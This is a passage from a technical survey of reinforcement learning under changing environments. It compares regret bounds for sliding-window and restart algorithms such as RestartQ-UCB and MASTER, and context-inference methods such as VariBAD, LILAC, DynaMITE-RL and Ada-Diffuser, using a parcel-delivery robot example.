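The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute changes in probability over all next states. When the tiles go from dry to wet, the probability of a safe crossing falls by 0.55 and that of a fall rises by 0.55, so the change uses up 1.1 of the budget. A new destination uses up 1. A budget of 10 therefore covers nine changes of the floor, ten changes of destination or thousands of tiny changes. (Mao and colleagues also let rewards and dynamics depend on the step within the episode, and they add up the changes over those steps too.)

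### How long the window should be

Suppose that an agent takes $T$ steps in all and bases its estimates on the last $W$ transitions. The random error of an average over $W$ samples is about $1/\sqrt{W}$, so over the whole run sampling error costs about $T/\sqrt{W}$. The other cost is staleness. After a change of size $\delta$, outdated transitions remain in the window for $W$ steps and distort the estimates by up to $\delta$, which costs up to $W\delta$. Over all changes, this adds up to $W\Delta$:

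$$\text{regret} \approx \frac{T}{\sqrt{W}} + W\Delta$$

A longer window lowers the first cost and raises the second. They are equal at $W=(T/\Delta)^{2/3}$, where each comes to $\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

For a million steps and a budget of 10, ignoring constants, the window is about 2,150 steps and each part of the regret is about 21,500. (A window of about 1,360 steps minimises the total regret, but the total is less than 6 per cent lower there.) In a stationary problem, the agent could use all its data and its regret would be only about $\sqrt{T}$, or 1,000.

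A window that is too short is safer than one that is too long. A window ten times too short raises the total from 43,000 to about 70,000, while one ten times too long raises it to about 222,000, nearly all of which comes from staleness.

If the budget $\Delta$ grows more slowly than $T$, so does $\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, and the loss per step shrinks in a longer run. If the environment drifts at a steady rate, doubling the number of steps doubles both the budget and the regret, so the loss per step stays at about 0.043 in this example.

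### From the estimate to working algorithms

In *A Sliding-Window Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes with Arbitrarily Changing Rewards*, Gajane, Ortner and Auer (2018) analysed a sliding window for MDPs that change abruptly a limited number of times, and conjectured that regret could also be bounded in terms of the amount of variation, $\Delta$. In *Variational Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), they proved a bound of order $\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ over $T$ steps, but for an algorithm that restarts on a schedule based on the variation.

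*Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2020) gives a bound for a sliding-window algorithm that contains both terms derived above. Because data from a drifting environment can make a possible transition look almost impossible, the algorithm must also widen the range of dynamics it treats as plausible by $\eta$. This adds terms of about $W\Delta_p/\eta$ and $T\eta$. Even with the best choice of $W$ and $\eta$, the total grows as $\Delta^{1/4}T^{3/4}$, which is about 56,000 in the example.

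Mao and colleagues avoid this drawback with RestartQ-UCB, a form of Q-learning that divides learning into periods and restarts at the beginning of each one. At each restart, the algorithm deletes its estimates and sets every value to the highest possible return, so that each action looks attractive until the agent has tried it. A robot that gave up on the short route during a wet spell will then try the tiles again and can discover that they have dried. The best number of periods is $\Delta^{2/3}T^{1/3}$, ignoring the numbers of states, actions and steps per episode. In the example, this gives 464 periods of about 2,150 steps, the same length as the best window.

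How an algorithm explores after a restart matters as much as the restart itself. Mao and colleagues tested RestartQ-UCB on a simulated task designed to be hard to explore. Under abrupt changes, it earned 1.36 times as much reward as the same algorithm without restarts, and 2.52 times as much as a method that restarted but explored only through occasional random actions.

### What no algorithm can beat in the worst case

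Mao and colleagues also prove that for any algorithm there is a changing MDP in which its dynamic regret is at least of order

$$S^{1/3}A^{1/3}\Delta^{1/3}H^{2/3}T^{2/3}$$

for $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode. The guarantee for RestartQ-UCB matches this except that it has $H$ in place of $H^{2/3}$.

Their hard case consists of $L$ segments, each a difficult learning problem. The reward function never changes, but the dynamics change abruptly between segments, so that nothing the agent has learned helps in the next one. The rate follows from a rough calculation. Learning a segment of $T/L$ steps incurs regret of about $\sqrt{T/L}$, so the total over all $L$ segments is about $\sqrt{LT}$. To make a segment this hard, good and bad actions must differ by only about $\sqrt{L/T}$, and $L$ changes of that size use up $L\sqrt{L/T}$ of the budget. Setting this equal to $\Delta$ gives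 $L=\Delta^{2/3}T^{1/3}$ and a regret of $\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

With the numbers from the example, the worst case has 464 unrelated segments and changes of only about 0.02. A floor that alternates between dry and wet is different because the agent can reuse what it learned during the last wet spell. The lower bound therefore does not rule out a much better result from a context model on such a floor.

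A few large changes are also easier to handle than many small ones, even if no condition ever returns. Nine changes of the floor divide the run into ten stationary segments. An agent that restarted exactly at each change would have a regret of about $\sqrt{10\,T}$, or 3,200. But according to Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, earlier methods with a fixed window, restart period or discount factor achieve a regret of at best $L^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, which is about 21,500 here. To do better, the agent has to restart when something changes.

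### Restarting without knowing the budget

A fixed schedule also depends on the variation budget, which designers rarely know. Touati and Vincent (2020), in *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes*, give recent data more weight, but their main guarantee requires the budget or an upper limit on it. Mao and colleagues offer a second algorithm that learns how often to restart. It tries one frequency for a while, records the reward and then favours the frequencies that have earned high rewards. This search adds about $T^{3/4}$ to the regret. In the example, that is 31,600, which is more than the regret of 21,500 from using the right frequency from the start.

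Wei and Luo's method, MASTER, needs neither the budget nor the number of changes. It is a wrapper around an existing algorithm for stationary problems. In each round, which in an episodic task means a whole episode, the base algorithm must supply an optimistic estimate of the best achievable reward. Many algorithms compute such an estimate anyway to guide exploration. MASTER then works as follows:

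1. It divides time into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rounds.
2. One copy of the base algorithm covers the whole block, and MASTER adds fresh copies for shorter stretches at random. In a block of 1,024 rounds, for example, each of the 16 stretches of 64 rounds typically gets a fresh copy with probability 1/4.
3. In every round, the copy with the shortest stretch acts and learns while the others pause.
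4. After every round, MASTER runs two tests for a change. If either detects one, MASTER deletes everything and begins again with a block of one round.

The fresh copies are necessary because an experienced copy rarely retries an action that used to do badly. The first test detects improvements, such as tiles that have dried. It signals a change if a copy that has just finished its stretch earned clearly more than the lowest optimistic estimate so far in the block, which should not happen in a stationary environment. The second test detects deterioration, such as tiles that have become wet. It signals a change if the rewards since the start of the block fall clearly short of the optimistic estimates.

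The table compares the guarantees for a million steps, a budget of 10 and ten segments, ignoring constants, logarithms and the size of the problem.

| Method | Growth of dynamic regret | In the example | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window with safety margin | $\Delta^{1/4}T^{3/4}$ | 56,000 | Budget |
| RestartQ-UCB | $\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | 21,500 | Budget |
| Restarts with a learned frequency | $\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}+T^{3/4}$ | 53,000 | Neither budget nor number of changes |
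| MASTER | The smaller of $\sqrt{LT}$ and $\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}+\sqrt{T}$ | 3,200 | Neither budget nor number of changes |

In tasks without episodes, MASTER achieves this rate only if the designer knows either how long it can take to get from one state to another, or both the budget and the number of changes.

### Whether MASTER's tests ever detect anything

For MASTER, the constants and logarithms that the table ignores turn out to be decisive. "Clearly more" in the first test means more by a margin that, for a stretch of $t$ rounds, is at least

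$$\frac{54\,(\log_2 T+1)\,\ln(T/\delta)}{\sqrt{t}}$$

where $\delta$, a number below 1, is the failure probability that the designer allows. Since every reward lies between 0 and 1, no two averages can differ by more than 1. For a million rounds, however, the margin is at least 15.6 even for a stretch as long as the whole run. The margin of the second test is a third as large, at least 5.2. Neither test can ever signal a change.

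Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024) found this problem in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* They prove that the two tests can both work only if the run has at least 1.24 billion rounds. A robot making 100 deliveries a day would need about 34,000 years to reach that number. By their formula, the second test alone could work from about 80 million rounds. Even for a bandit with two actions, a problem with a single state, Wei and Luo's proposed margins raise the minimum for both tests to 143 billion rounds. MASTER's regret guarantee is no better than the worst possible regret, $T$, until the run exceeds about $4\times10^{14}$ rounds.

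Gerogiannis and colleagues also simulated bandits with five actions for 100,000 rounds, with 4,000 runs per setting. MASTER detected no changes in any setting. It performed much like an algorithm that restarted with a probability of 5 per cent in every round. Standard bandit algorithms combined with a change-point detector did better. In a setting with ten evenly spaced changes of moderate size, one of them signalled nine changes on average.

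The simulations cover only bandits, but the margin calculation applies to every base algorithm that meets MASTER's assumptions. A designer could lower the margins by hand, but would then lose Wei and Luo's guarantee. For runs of realistic length, a change-point detector is the better trigger for restarts.

### The cost of recomputing values

An agent that knows exactly what has changed must still compute new values. *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning* (Papadimitriou and Peng, 2023) shows that this can require a lot of computation. The paper considers an MDP with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode. An adversary changes one state–action pair at a time, in the hardest case only by moving some probability from one next state to another. The algorithm sees each change and must keep an approximate value of the starting state up to date.

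In the worst case, the average time per change must be almost proportional to $S\times A\times H$, even if the algorithm only has to tell whether the best policy is worth at least $H/4$ at some point or never more than $H/100$. With a million states, ten actions and 100 steps, changing two probabilities can therefore require roughly a billion operations. Recomputing everything from scratch takes about as long if each action has only a few possible next states. Papadimitriou and Peng conclude that restarting may be preferable to updating.

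Their proof assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, a widely accepted conjecture that is stronger than P ≠ NP. Roughly, it states that for sufficiently complicated logical formulas with $n$ true-or-false variables, no algorithm can find values that make the formula true much faster than by trying all $2^n$ combinations.

Adding a new action to a state takes much less time. The time depends on the number of steps and the required precision, but not on the number of states. Changes with only local effects are also quick to handle. When the tiles get wet, the parcel robot has to recompute the values of just two states, the tiles and the hall.

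### Changing rewards and changing dynamics

The total budget $\Delta$ gives reward changes and dynamics changes equal weight, but their effects can differ. Mao and colleagues show that, between two restarts, the optimal value of an action can shift by at most $\Delta_r + H\Delta_p$, where both budgets cover only that period. The factor $H$ appears because a changed transition can lose the agent its rewards in all the remaining steps, whereas a changed reward affects only the step where the agent receives it. The loss from stale data that Cheung and colleagues derive has a similar form, $W(\Delta_r + D\Delta_p)$, where $D$ is the longest average time the agent needs to get from one state to another.

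These are worst cases. The parcel robot receives at most one reward per trip, so a fall loses it no more reward than a wrong door does. As calculated earlier, mixed goals lower its reward more than mixed floors do.

*Dynamic* regret grows at the same rate in $T$ and $\Delta$ whether the rewards or the dynamics change. The best possible rate is $\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ in Mao and colleagues' hard case, where only the dynamics change. Wei and Luo note that the best possible rate is the same in a bandit, where only the rewards can change because there is just one state.

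The difference is greater for *static* regret. *Online Markov Decision Processes* by Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2009) belongs to a line of research in which an adversary chooses the rewards but the transitions stay fixed. According to Wei and Luo, most of this work considers only static regret. Fixed transitions help because an agent that knows them and has seen a past episode's full reward function can calculate what any other policy would have earned in that episode.

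An algorithm can have low static regret and still perform poorly when the goal keeps changing. If parcels go to A and B equally often on a dry floor, a robot that makes the best fixed choice has no static regret but earns half as much as an oracle.

If the dynamics can also change arbitrarily, even low static regret may be out of reach in practice. Mao and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Radanovic and colleagues for the result that achieving regret that grows more slowly than $T$ is computationally hard against an arbitrarily changing opponent, which can alter both the rewards and the dynamics. The result matters for static regret because dynamic regret can grow in proportion to $T$ whatever the agent's computing power. This happens when arbitrary changes, whether to rewards or dynamics, use up a budget proportional to $T$.

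### Using patterns in the drift

The worst case has no pattern that the agent could exploit. Dam (2025), in *Optimal Regret Bounds via Low-Rank Structured Variation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, assumes instead that a few common causes explain most of the drift in the dynamics:

$$P_{t+1}-P_t=\sum_{k=1}^{K}u_k(t)\,v_k w_k^{\top}+\epsilon_t$$

$P_t$ is the table of transition probabilities, with a row for each state–action pair and a column for each next state. For each cause $k$, $v_k$ describes which rows the cause affects, $w_k$ describes how it moves probability between next states, and $u_k(t)$ is its strength at time $t$. The remainder $\epsilon_t$ consists of rare local shocks. If rain wets several tiled paths to the same door, $v_k$ marks those paths, $w_k$ moves probability from arriving to falling, and $u_k(t)$ varies with how heavily it rains. A burst pipe on one path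 would be a shock, included in $\epsilon_t$.

Dam's algorithm, SVUCRL, estimates these patterns from recent changes, forecasts how strongly each cause will act next, and combines the forecast with the observed frequencies. Its regret bound contains terms of order $\sqrt{T}$ and $\sqrt{KT}$, plus terms that multiply the budget by the longest time between policy updates. If that time is at most $\sqrt{T}$, the budget terms come to about 10,000 in the example, less than half of RestartQ-UCB's 21,500.

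However, the bound conflicts with a known result. In a problem with a single state, the dynamics cannot change, so the assumption about their drift holds trivially. For a fixed budget of reward changes, the bound then grows only as $\sqrt{T}$, but Dam quotes $T^{2/3}$ as the best possible rate for such problems. One probable cause is that SVUCRL averages rewards over the entire run without allowing for their drift. The improvement remains unproven because the paper reports no experiments, but its description of drift could still be useful for a context model.

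### Forgetting in continuous control

Iten and colleagues extend the theory to robots with continuous states and actions. They model the dynamics with a Gaussian process, which gives both predictions and their uncertainty. Old data bias the predictions and make the model overconfident, because its uncertainty shrinks with every data point, even an outdated one. The agent earns a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, so overconfidence also reduces the agent's incentive to explore what has changed.

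The team tried both remedies, emptying the buffer at regular intervals and keeping a sliding window of recent episodes. If $p$ is the interval or window length in episodes, the dynamic regret over $N$ episodes is at most of order

$$N\sqrt{\frac{\gamma_p^3}{p}}+\gamma_p\,p^{3/2}P_N$$

where $P_N$ is the variation budget of the dynamics and $\gamma_p$ measures how hard they are to learn. The trade-off is the same as before, except that staleness grows faster, with $p^{3/2}$. If $p$ is about $\sqrt{N}$, the bound grows roughly as $N^{3/4}$ for a fixed budget. If the agent keeps everything, the bound grows faster than $N$ unless the dynamics never change. As an upper limit, this does not prove that such an agent must fail, but the experiments suggest that it often does.

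For larger problems, the researchers replaced the Gaussian process with neural networks. They also periodically moved the weights of the model and the policy a fifth of the way towards new random values, which weakens what the networks retain from deleted data. In simulations, the motors of a pendulum and of running and hopping robots gradually lost strength. Both forgetting methods accumulated much less regret than a version that kept all its data. All three performed about equally well before the decline began.

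In a hardware test, a remote-controlled car had to turn and park. At full throttle, sliding into place worked best. From episode 14, the maximum throttle gradually fell until ordinary parking worked better. After 30 episodes, the agent with resets could park the weakened car, but the agent that had kept all its data could not.

In all these tests the motors weakened and never recovered. Forgetting is particularly well suited to this one-way decline. Iten and colleagues leave abrupt and cyclic changes to future work. If full throttle returned, their agent would have to relearn how to slide, because it would have deleted the data from the first 14 episodes.

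## Inferring and predicting the hidden context

To avoid relearning conditions that return, an agent needs a belief about the current context. If the context changes, the agent also needs a way to predict the next one. The parcel robot example is simple enough that both the belief and the prediction can be calculated exactly.

### A belief that stops improving

Suppose the robot knows that its parcel goes to A, and that the short route causes a fall 5 per cent of the time on dry tiles and 60 per cent of the time on wet ones. It cannot see whether the tiles are wet, and its belief that they are is 0.1. It takes the short route and falls. Bayes' rule then gives a new belief:

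$$b' = \frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.05} = 0.571$$

The floor has a 5 per cent chance of switching to the other condition between episodes, so the belief at the start of the next episode is $0.95 \times 0.571 + 0.05 \times 0.429 = 0.564$. A method that alternates between an update and a prediction in this way is called a Bayes filter.

At a belief of 0.564, the short route is worth 0.518 and the long one 0.590, so the robot takes the long route. It learns nothing about the tiles there, so only the prediction step changes its belief, moving it a tenth of the way towards 0.5 after every episode. The short route is better only at a belief below about 0.40, so the robot never tries the tiles again, even if they dried the same night. It averages 0.590 per parcel from then on, even though its filter is exact and each choice is the best one for the next delivery. A robot that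 always knew the floor's condition would average 0.680.

To escape, the robot must sometimes take the short route for what it will learn. At a belief of 0.5, such a test lowers the expected reward of that trip by 0.044. The robot gets across with probability 0.675, and its belief at the start of the next episode is then 0.317, low enough to make the short route the better choice. The expected gain is 0.026 on the next delivery and 0.073 on the next two together, so the test is worthwhile only if the robot has at least three deliveries left, including the test itself. A policy that fully accounts for such future benefits is called Bayes-optimal. It explores only when exploring raises the expected return over the remaining time.

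### Learning to infer the context

The exact filter works because the robot knows the probability of a fall in each context. In most problems, an agent has to learn these probabilities, and there may be infinitely many contexts. The agent then can't compute exact beliefs or a Bayes-optimal policy. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) replaces both with neural networks trained on many tasks from the same family, each with its own context.

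VariBAD represents the context by a short vector of numbers, $z$, whose meaning the networks work out for themselves. An encoder reads the transitions so far and produces a belief about $z$ in the form of a Gaussian distribution. A decoder uses $z$ to predict next states and rewards. At each step $t$, training raises the following quantity:

$$\text{ELBO}_t = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid \tau_{:t})}\big[\log p(\tau_{:H} \mid z)\big] - \text{KL}\big(q(z \mid \tau_{:t}) \,\|\, q(z \mid \tau_{:t-1})\big)$$

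Here $\tau_{:t}$ is the record up to step $t$, $\tau_{:H}$ is the record of the whole task, and $q$ is the encoder's belief. The first term is higher when the decoder can predict the whole record from the belief, including the part after step $t$, which is available during training. An encoder that has seen a single fall must therefore produce a $z$ that helps to predict the later crossings. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. It keeps the belief close to the previous one unless the new transition justifies a change. ELBO stands for evidence lower bound, because it never exceeds the log-probability that the model assigns to the observed data.

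The policy receives the state together with the mean and spread of the belief, so it can act differently when the context is uncertain. It learns by ordinary on-policy reinforcement learning. In a new task, the decoder is no longer needed and no network weights change, so the policy adapts only through updates to the belief.

PEARL, which Rakelly and colleagues introduced in the same year, handles uncertainty more crudely. *Task-Aware Virtual Training* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes PEARL as having no decoder. Its encoder learns by reducing the error in soft actor-critic's value estimates, plus a penalty that keeps the belief near a standard Gaussian. The policy receives one value of $z$ drawn at random from the belief and acts as if it were true, which is known as posterior sampling. But PEARL learns off-policy, so it needs fewer new samples.

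With posterior sampling, a robot at a belief of 0.5 would draw "dry" half of the time and take the short route, which has the advantage that it would never stop testing the tiles. But it would also test them on its last delivery, when the information is useless, and earn 0.569 on average instead of 0.590.

Zintgraf and colleagues compared the two ways of exploring in a grid where the agent had six episodes of 15 steps each to find a hidden goal. With exact posterior sampling, the agent repeatedly picked a cell that could hold the goal and walked straight there, often crossing cells it had already ruled out. It needed six episodes to match an agent that knew where the goal was. A Bayes-optimal agent searched the cells systematically and matched the agent that knew the goal from the second episode. VariBAD matched it from the third.

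Learned encoders are reliable only for contexts like those they were trained on. Kim and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to reach goals at certain distances, then tested it on goals at other distances. PEARL's encoder had trouble telling the goals apart. VariBAD's encoder separated the training goals but did not place the new ones sensibly among them. Kim and colleagues address this by making the distance between two tasks' values of $z$ match the difference between the tasks' rewards and dynamics, and by also training the policy on artificial tasks.

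VariBAD and PEARL also assume that the context stays fixed throughout a task, which can make a belief far too firm. If the parcel robot made this assumption and started from a belief of 0.5, 20 safe crossings would reduce the odds of a wet floor to about 1 in 33 million. If the tiles then became wet, the robot would have to fall seven times in a row before it changed its route. Its filter instead allows a 5 per cent chance of a switch, so its belief in "wet" never drops below 0.083. A single fall is then enough to make it change its route, even if the tiles are dry and the fall was bad luck.

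### LILAC: predicting the next episode's context

The method of Xie and colleagues, called LILAC (Lifelong Latent Actor-Critic), uses their dynamic-parameter MDP, where each episode's context depends on the previous one. The contexts $z^i$ and the records $\tau^i$ of $N$ episodes then have the joint probability

$$p(z^{1:N}, \tau^{1:N}) = p(z^1)\,p(\tau^1 \mid z^1)\prod_{i=2}^{N} p(z^i \mid z^{i-1})\,p(\tau^i \mid z^i)$$

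LILAC models the environment as a Markov chain of contexts, each with its own stationary MDP. To learn this model, it uses an encoder that infers the context from a finished episode, a decoder that predicts next states and rewards, and an LSTM (a recurrent network with a memory) that predicts the next context from those of past episodes. The actor and critic come from soft actor-critic and receive the context $z$ as an extra input.

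Training maximises the sum of two lower bounds. One concerns the representation of the context:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} = \mathbb{E}_{q}\sum_{i}\Big[\sum_{t}\log p(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t, z^i) - \text{KL}\big(q(z^i \mid \tau^i)\,\|\,p(z^i \mid z^{i-1})\big)\Big]$$

This objective is much like VariBAD's, except for the last term. VariBAD compares the new belief with the old one, as if the context had not changed, whereas LILAC compares it with the LSTM's prediction. This trains the LSTM to predict the next context and pushes the encoder towards contexts that follow one another predictably.

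The other bound concerns the policy in the coming episode $i$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} = \mathbb{E}_{z^i \sim p(z^i \mid \tau^{1:i-1})}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t; z^i) - \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, z^i)\Big]$$

This is soft actor-critic's usual objective of reward plus entropy, for a policy that depends on the predicted context. The derivation treats the reward as the log-probability that an action is optimal, so the two bounds can be added to give a lower bound on the joint log-probability of past events and optimal future actions.

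A cycle of LILAC runs as follows:

1. The LSTM predicts a distribution for the coming context, and the agent draws one value of $z$ from it.
2. The policy uses this value for the whole episode.
3. The agent adds the episode to its replay buffer.
4. The networks train on a batch of stored episodes, and the encoder infers each episode's context from that episode's own record.

The last step gives every transition in the buffer an estimated context label, so old data do no harm.

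Xie and colleagues tested LILAC in four simulated environments, one of them in two versions.

| Environment | What changes | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm reaching for a target | Hidden target | 0.5 radians along a circle per episode |
| Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner | Target speed; in the other version also the wind | Sine waves |
| Minitaur, a four-legged robot | Body mass, from 0.25 to 1.75 | Sine wave |
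| Open 2D world with food and obstacles | Wind and the strength of actions | Sine and cosine waves, every 100 steps |

LILAC earned higher and steadier returns than its competitors in every environment, with three random seeds per method. Like soft actor-critic, the on-policy method PPO settled on averaged behaviour, even after 10 million steps. A third competitor, SLAC, infers hidden variables within an episode but does not model how one episode leads to the next, and its returns rose and fell with the cycle of tasks.

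In another test, the arm's target moved by 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 radians per episode, and LILAC performed about equally well at all four speeds. This is good evidence that it predicts the target's next position, because the reward of an agent that returned to the previous target would fall as the speed rose. On a circle of radius 0.1, that agent would miss by 0.02 at the lowest speed and 0.08 at the highest. LILAC did as well as soft actor-critic when the target stayed still. It did somewhat worse when the target moved, probably because the LSTM's predictions were imprecise.

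However, all these changes follow fixed waves. In the speed test, the target repeated every 8 to 31 episodes. The experiments show that LILAC can learn a regular cycle, but none of them includes a context that changes at random times or in random directions.

LILAC's main limitation is that it uses one estimate of the context for the whole episode. If the LSTM predicts a dry floor and the tiles are wet, the robot does not correct the estimate until the episode is over. Xie and colleagues suggest combining the prediction with evidence from the episode so far, as a Bayes filter would. The policy also receives a single sampled context with no measure of its reliability, so it cannot decide when a test trip is worthwhile.

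### Contexts that change during an episode

Liang, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *DynaMITE-RL*, adapted VariBAD to contexts that last for only part of an episode. They call each stretch with a constant context a session. A session may end at any step, and the next session's context depends on the previous session's. The agent observes neither the context nor when it changes. One of their examples is a recommender system whose user likes action films for a while and then prefers something else.

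DynaMITE-RL makes three changes to VariBAD's training:

- The encoder also estimates whether a session has just ended, and its belief about the new context starts from the old one.
- The decoder reconstructs only transitions from the current session. VariBAD's decoder tries to predict the whole record, but after a switch no single $z$ can fit both halves.
- A consistency penalty applies whenever the belief moves away from the one it will reach at the end of the session. Within a session, more data should bring the belief closer to the truth.

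The team compared the method with VariBAD and four others. The table gives average returns over five seeds (three for the scratching task), and higher is better.

| Task | VariBAD | Best of the other four | DynaMITE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with two alternating goals | 31.8 | 38.5 | 42.9 |
| Arm following a moving target | −102.4 | −96.2 | −8.4 |
| Runner, changing direction | −242.5 | −202.4 | −68.5 |
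| Runner, changing target speed | −363.5 | −312.3 | −146.0 |
| Runner, changing speed and wind | −188.5 | −155.3 | −42.8 |
| Arm scratching a person's moving itch | 81.8 | 114.6 | 231.2 |

In the grid, VariBAD found the first goal and stayed there after the reward had moved to the other.

Most of DynaMITE-RL's advantage comes from the link between successive contexts. In a version of the moving-target task where agents learned from recorded data, the full method scored −15.5 and an oracle scored −4.8. Removing the consistency penalty lowered the method's score to −33.2. Removing the link between contexts lowered it to −95.0, little better than the −102.0 of a VariBAD-like method.

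Liang and colleagues also varied how often the target speed changed during a 400-step episode. DynaMITE-RL did slightly better than VariBAD when the speed never changed. As changes became more frequent, VariBAD's returns dropped sharply, while DynaMITE-RL's dropped much less. When the speed changed at every step, the two performed alike, because a one-step session leaves no time to gather evidence and then use it.

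Gospodinov and colleagues treat the case where the agent cannot fully observe the ordinary state either, which they model as a hidden-parameter POMDP. Their modified Dreamer agent, HiP-Dreamer, estimates the context from the latest 20 transitions. An encoder turns each transition $n$ into a guess $x_n$ with a variance $\sigma_n^2$, and Bayes' rule combines the guesses with a prior of mean $\mu_0$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$:

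$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_0^2} + \sum_{n}\frac{1}{\sigma_n^2}, \qquad \mu = \mu_0 + \sigma^2\sum_{n}\frac{x_n-\mu_0}{\sigma_n^2}$$

Transitions that reveal more about the context have a smaller variance, so they count more. For the parcel robot, a step over the tiles would count heavily and a step along the corridor hardly at all. The world model, actor and critic all receive the resulting estimate. HiP-Dreamer follows changes by letting old transitions drop out of the window, and does not predict the next context. When planning, the agent assumes that the context will stay the same for the next 15 steps.

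Plain Dreamer failed whenever the goal changed but often handled new dynamics. In extra tests with wind, disabled motors and different ground friction, the versions with and without the estimate performed about equally well over ten seeds. Gospodinov and colleagues suggest this is because new dynamics change how the agent must move but not which states it should reach, whereas a new goal changes both. They also tried to improve plain Dreamer by giving reward prediction more weight in training, but this made its other predictions worse and lowered performance.

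HiP-Dreamer failed when the target speed changed every 200 steps. The team thinks old transitions make the agent's estimate slow to update, and they are trying to make the agent forget them sooner. This is unlikely to be the whole cause, since a window of 20 transitions should contain no old data for most of the 200 steps between changes.

### Irregular changes and short stretches of evidence

A Markov chain that predicts each context from the previous one suits contexts that change smoothly. In *Wavelet Predictive Representations for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that such a chain accumulates errors when contexts change quickly and at irregular intervals. Their method, WISDOM, uses a wavelet transform to separate slow trends from fast fluctuations in the sequence of context estimates.

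The simplest kind, the Haar wavelet, takes neighbouring values in pairs and calculates each pair's average and difference. Suppose the robot's estimates of how wet the floor was on eight trips are 0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9. The averages of the pairs are 0.2, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. Averaging again gives 0.15 and 0.85, which removes the noise and makes the change in the middle stand out. The differences preserve the detail that averaging removes.

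WISDOM starts with filters of this kind and adjusts them during training. It repeats the splitting several times, keeps the slow trend and the most recent details, and turns them back into a context estimate for a soft actor-critic agent. It trains the filters with two goals. The first is to predict each estimate from all earlier ones. The second resembles learning a value function, in that the features at each moment should equal the current estimates plus the discounted features of the next moment. The features therefore summarise both the current context and where it is heading.

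The main test used eight robot-arm tasks, such as unlocking a door or pressing a button, from the Meta-World benchmark. The target position changed within the episode after random intervals of about 60 steps. The table averages the final success rates over the eight tasks, each run with six seeds.

| Method | How it treats the context | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| WISDOM | Wavelet features of past estimates | 97% |
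| COREP | Graph of causal relations | 84% |
| SeCBAD | Detects switches from the rewards | 69% |
| Soft actor-critic | Ignores it | 66% |
| PEARL | Infers it, assumes it is fixed | 66% |
| RL² | Recurrent network without an explicit context | 64% |
| TRIO | Predicts it with a Gaussian process | 12% |
| CEMRL | Sorts it into clusters | 7% |

Most of WISDOM's large lead comes from a few tasks. In door-unlocking, it succeeded 92 per cent of the time and soft actor-critic 2 per cent, but in three other tasks the difference was less than two percentage points. One fixed policy was evidently good enough for nearly all target positions in those three tasks.

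The lower half of the table shows that TRIO and CEMRL, which were designed for changing environments, lost to soft actor-critic on seven of the eight tasks. Wang and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate context models. With few clusters, CEMRL grouped different targets together, but using many made it too hard to train. TRIO depended on a well-chosen formula for measuring how similar two moments are. Both did much better on simpler running tasks, where the changes covered a narrower range. The comparison omits LILAC and DynaMITE-RL, so it does not directly test the claim that first-order Markov predictions are the problem.

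*Ada-Diffuser* (Feng, Ge and colleagues, 2026) proves that four consecutive observations are enough for an agent to identify a context that may change at every step: two from before the moment in question, one from that moment and one from after it. The proof requires that the next context and observation depend only on the present ones, and that different contexts lead to clearly different transitions. The agent can identify the context only up to relabelling, so it may use any code for "dry" and "wet" as long as the code is consistent.

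The observation *after* the moment causes a practical difficulty, because an agent has to act before it sees what happens next. Ada-Diffuser is a diffusion model, which generates a plan by starting from random noise and removing the noise in stages. It uses the half-finished plan in place of the missing observation:

1. It predicts the current context from the previous one.
2. With this context, it removes part of the noise from the current and next steps of the plan.
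3. It estimates the context again from the past observations and these rough steps.
4. It removes the remaining noise using the improved estimate.

The team measured how accurately they could recover the true wind from the context estimate in a running task. The mean squared error was 0.18 for the full method, 0.28 without the second estimate and 0.12 when the model was given the real future. An imagined next step is therefore a useful substitute for the real one, but it cannot reveal a switch that the model did not predict.

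Feng and colleagues trained Ada-Diffuser on recorded trajectories and tested it with five seeds. When the runner's target speed changed between episodes, Ada-Diffuser scored −45.8. A comparable diffusion planner scored −85.6 without a context estimate and −60.2 with DynaMITE-RL's estimate. When the wind changed at every step, Ada-Diffuser scored −73.5 and MetaDiffuser, a planner that learns its contexts from many environments, scored −105.6. The wind followed a sine wave, as in LILAC's tests, so this change was also regular.

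### When a prediction helps and when it misleads

A prediction matters most at the start of an episode, before the agent has any evidence from that episode. In the earlier example where the tiles stay in the same condition from one day to the next with probability 0.8, predicting from the previous day raised the robot's average from 0.590 to 0.635 per parcel.

Now suppose the cleaners start mopping every other day, so that the condition changes from one day to the next with probability 0.8. A robot that still expects dry tiles after a dry day earns 0.413 on those days, and its average drops to 0.502. The rule now loses about twice as much per parcel as it used to gain. Because the new pattern is as regular as the old one, a robot that learned it would average 0.635 again. But the robot gets only one example of the pattern per day, however many parcels it delivers, so it can learn what a condition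 is like much faster than it can learn which condition comes next. LILAC's LSTM has the same problem, since each episode provides only one new example of how contexts follow one another.

Ada-Diffuser's results show the effect of an outdated context model in a larger system. When Feng and colleagues stopped training the context networks after the first tenth of the run, the score in the changing wind fell from −73.5 to −110.4. This was worse than removing the context altogether, which gave −103.5. A context vector six times as large gave −102.4, only slightly better than no context.

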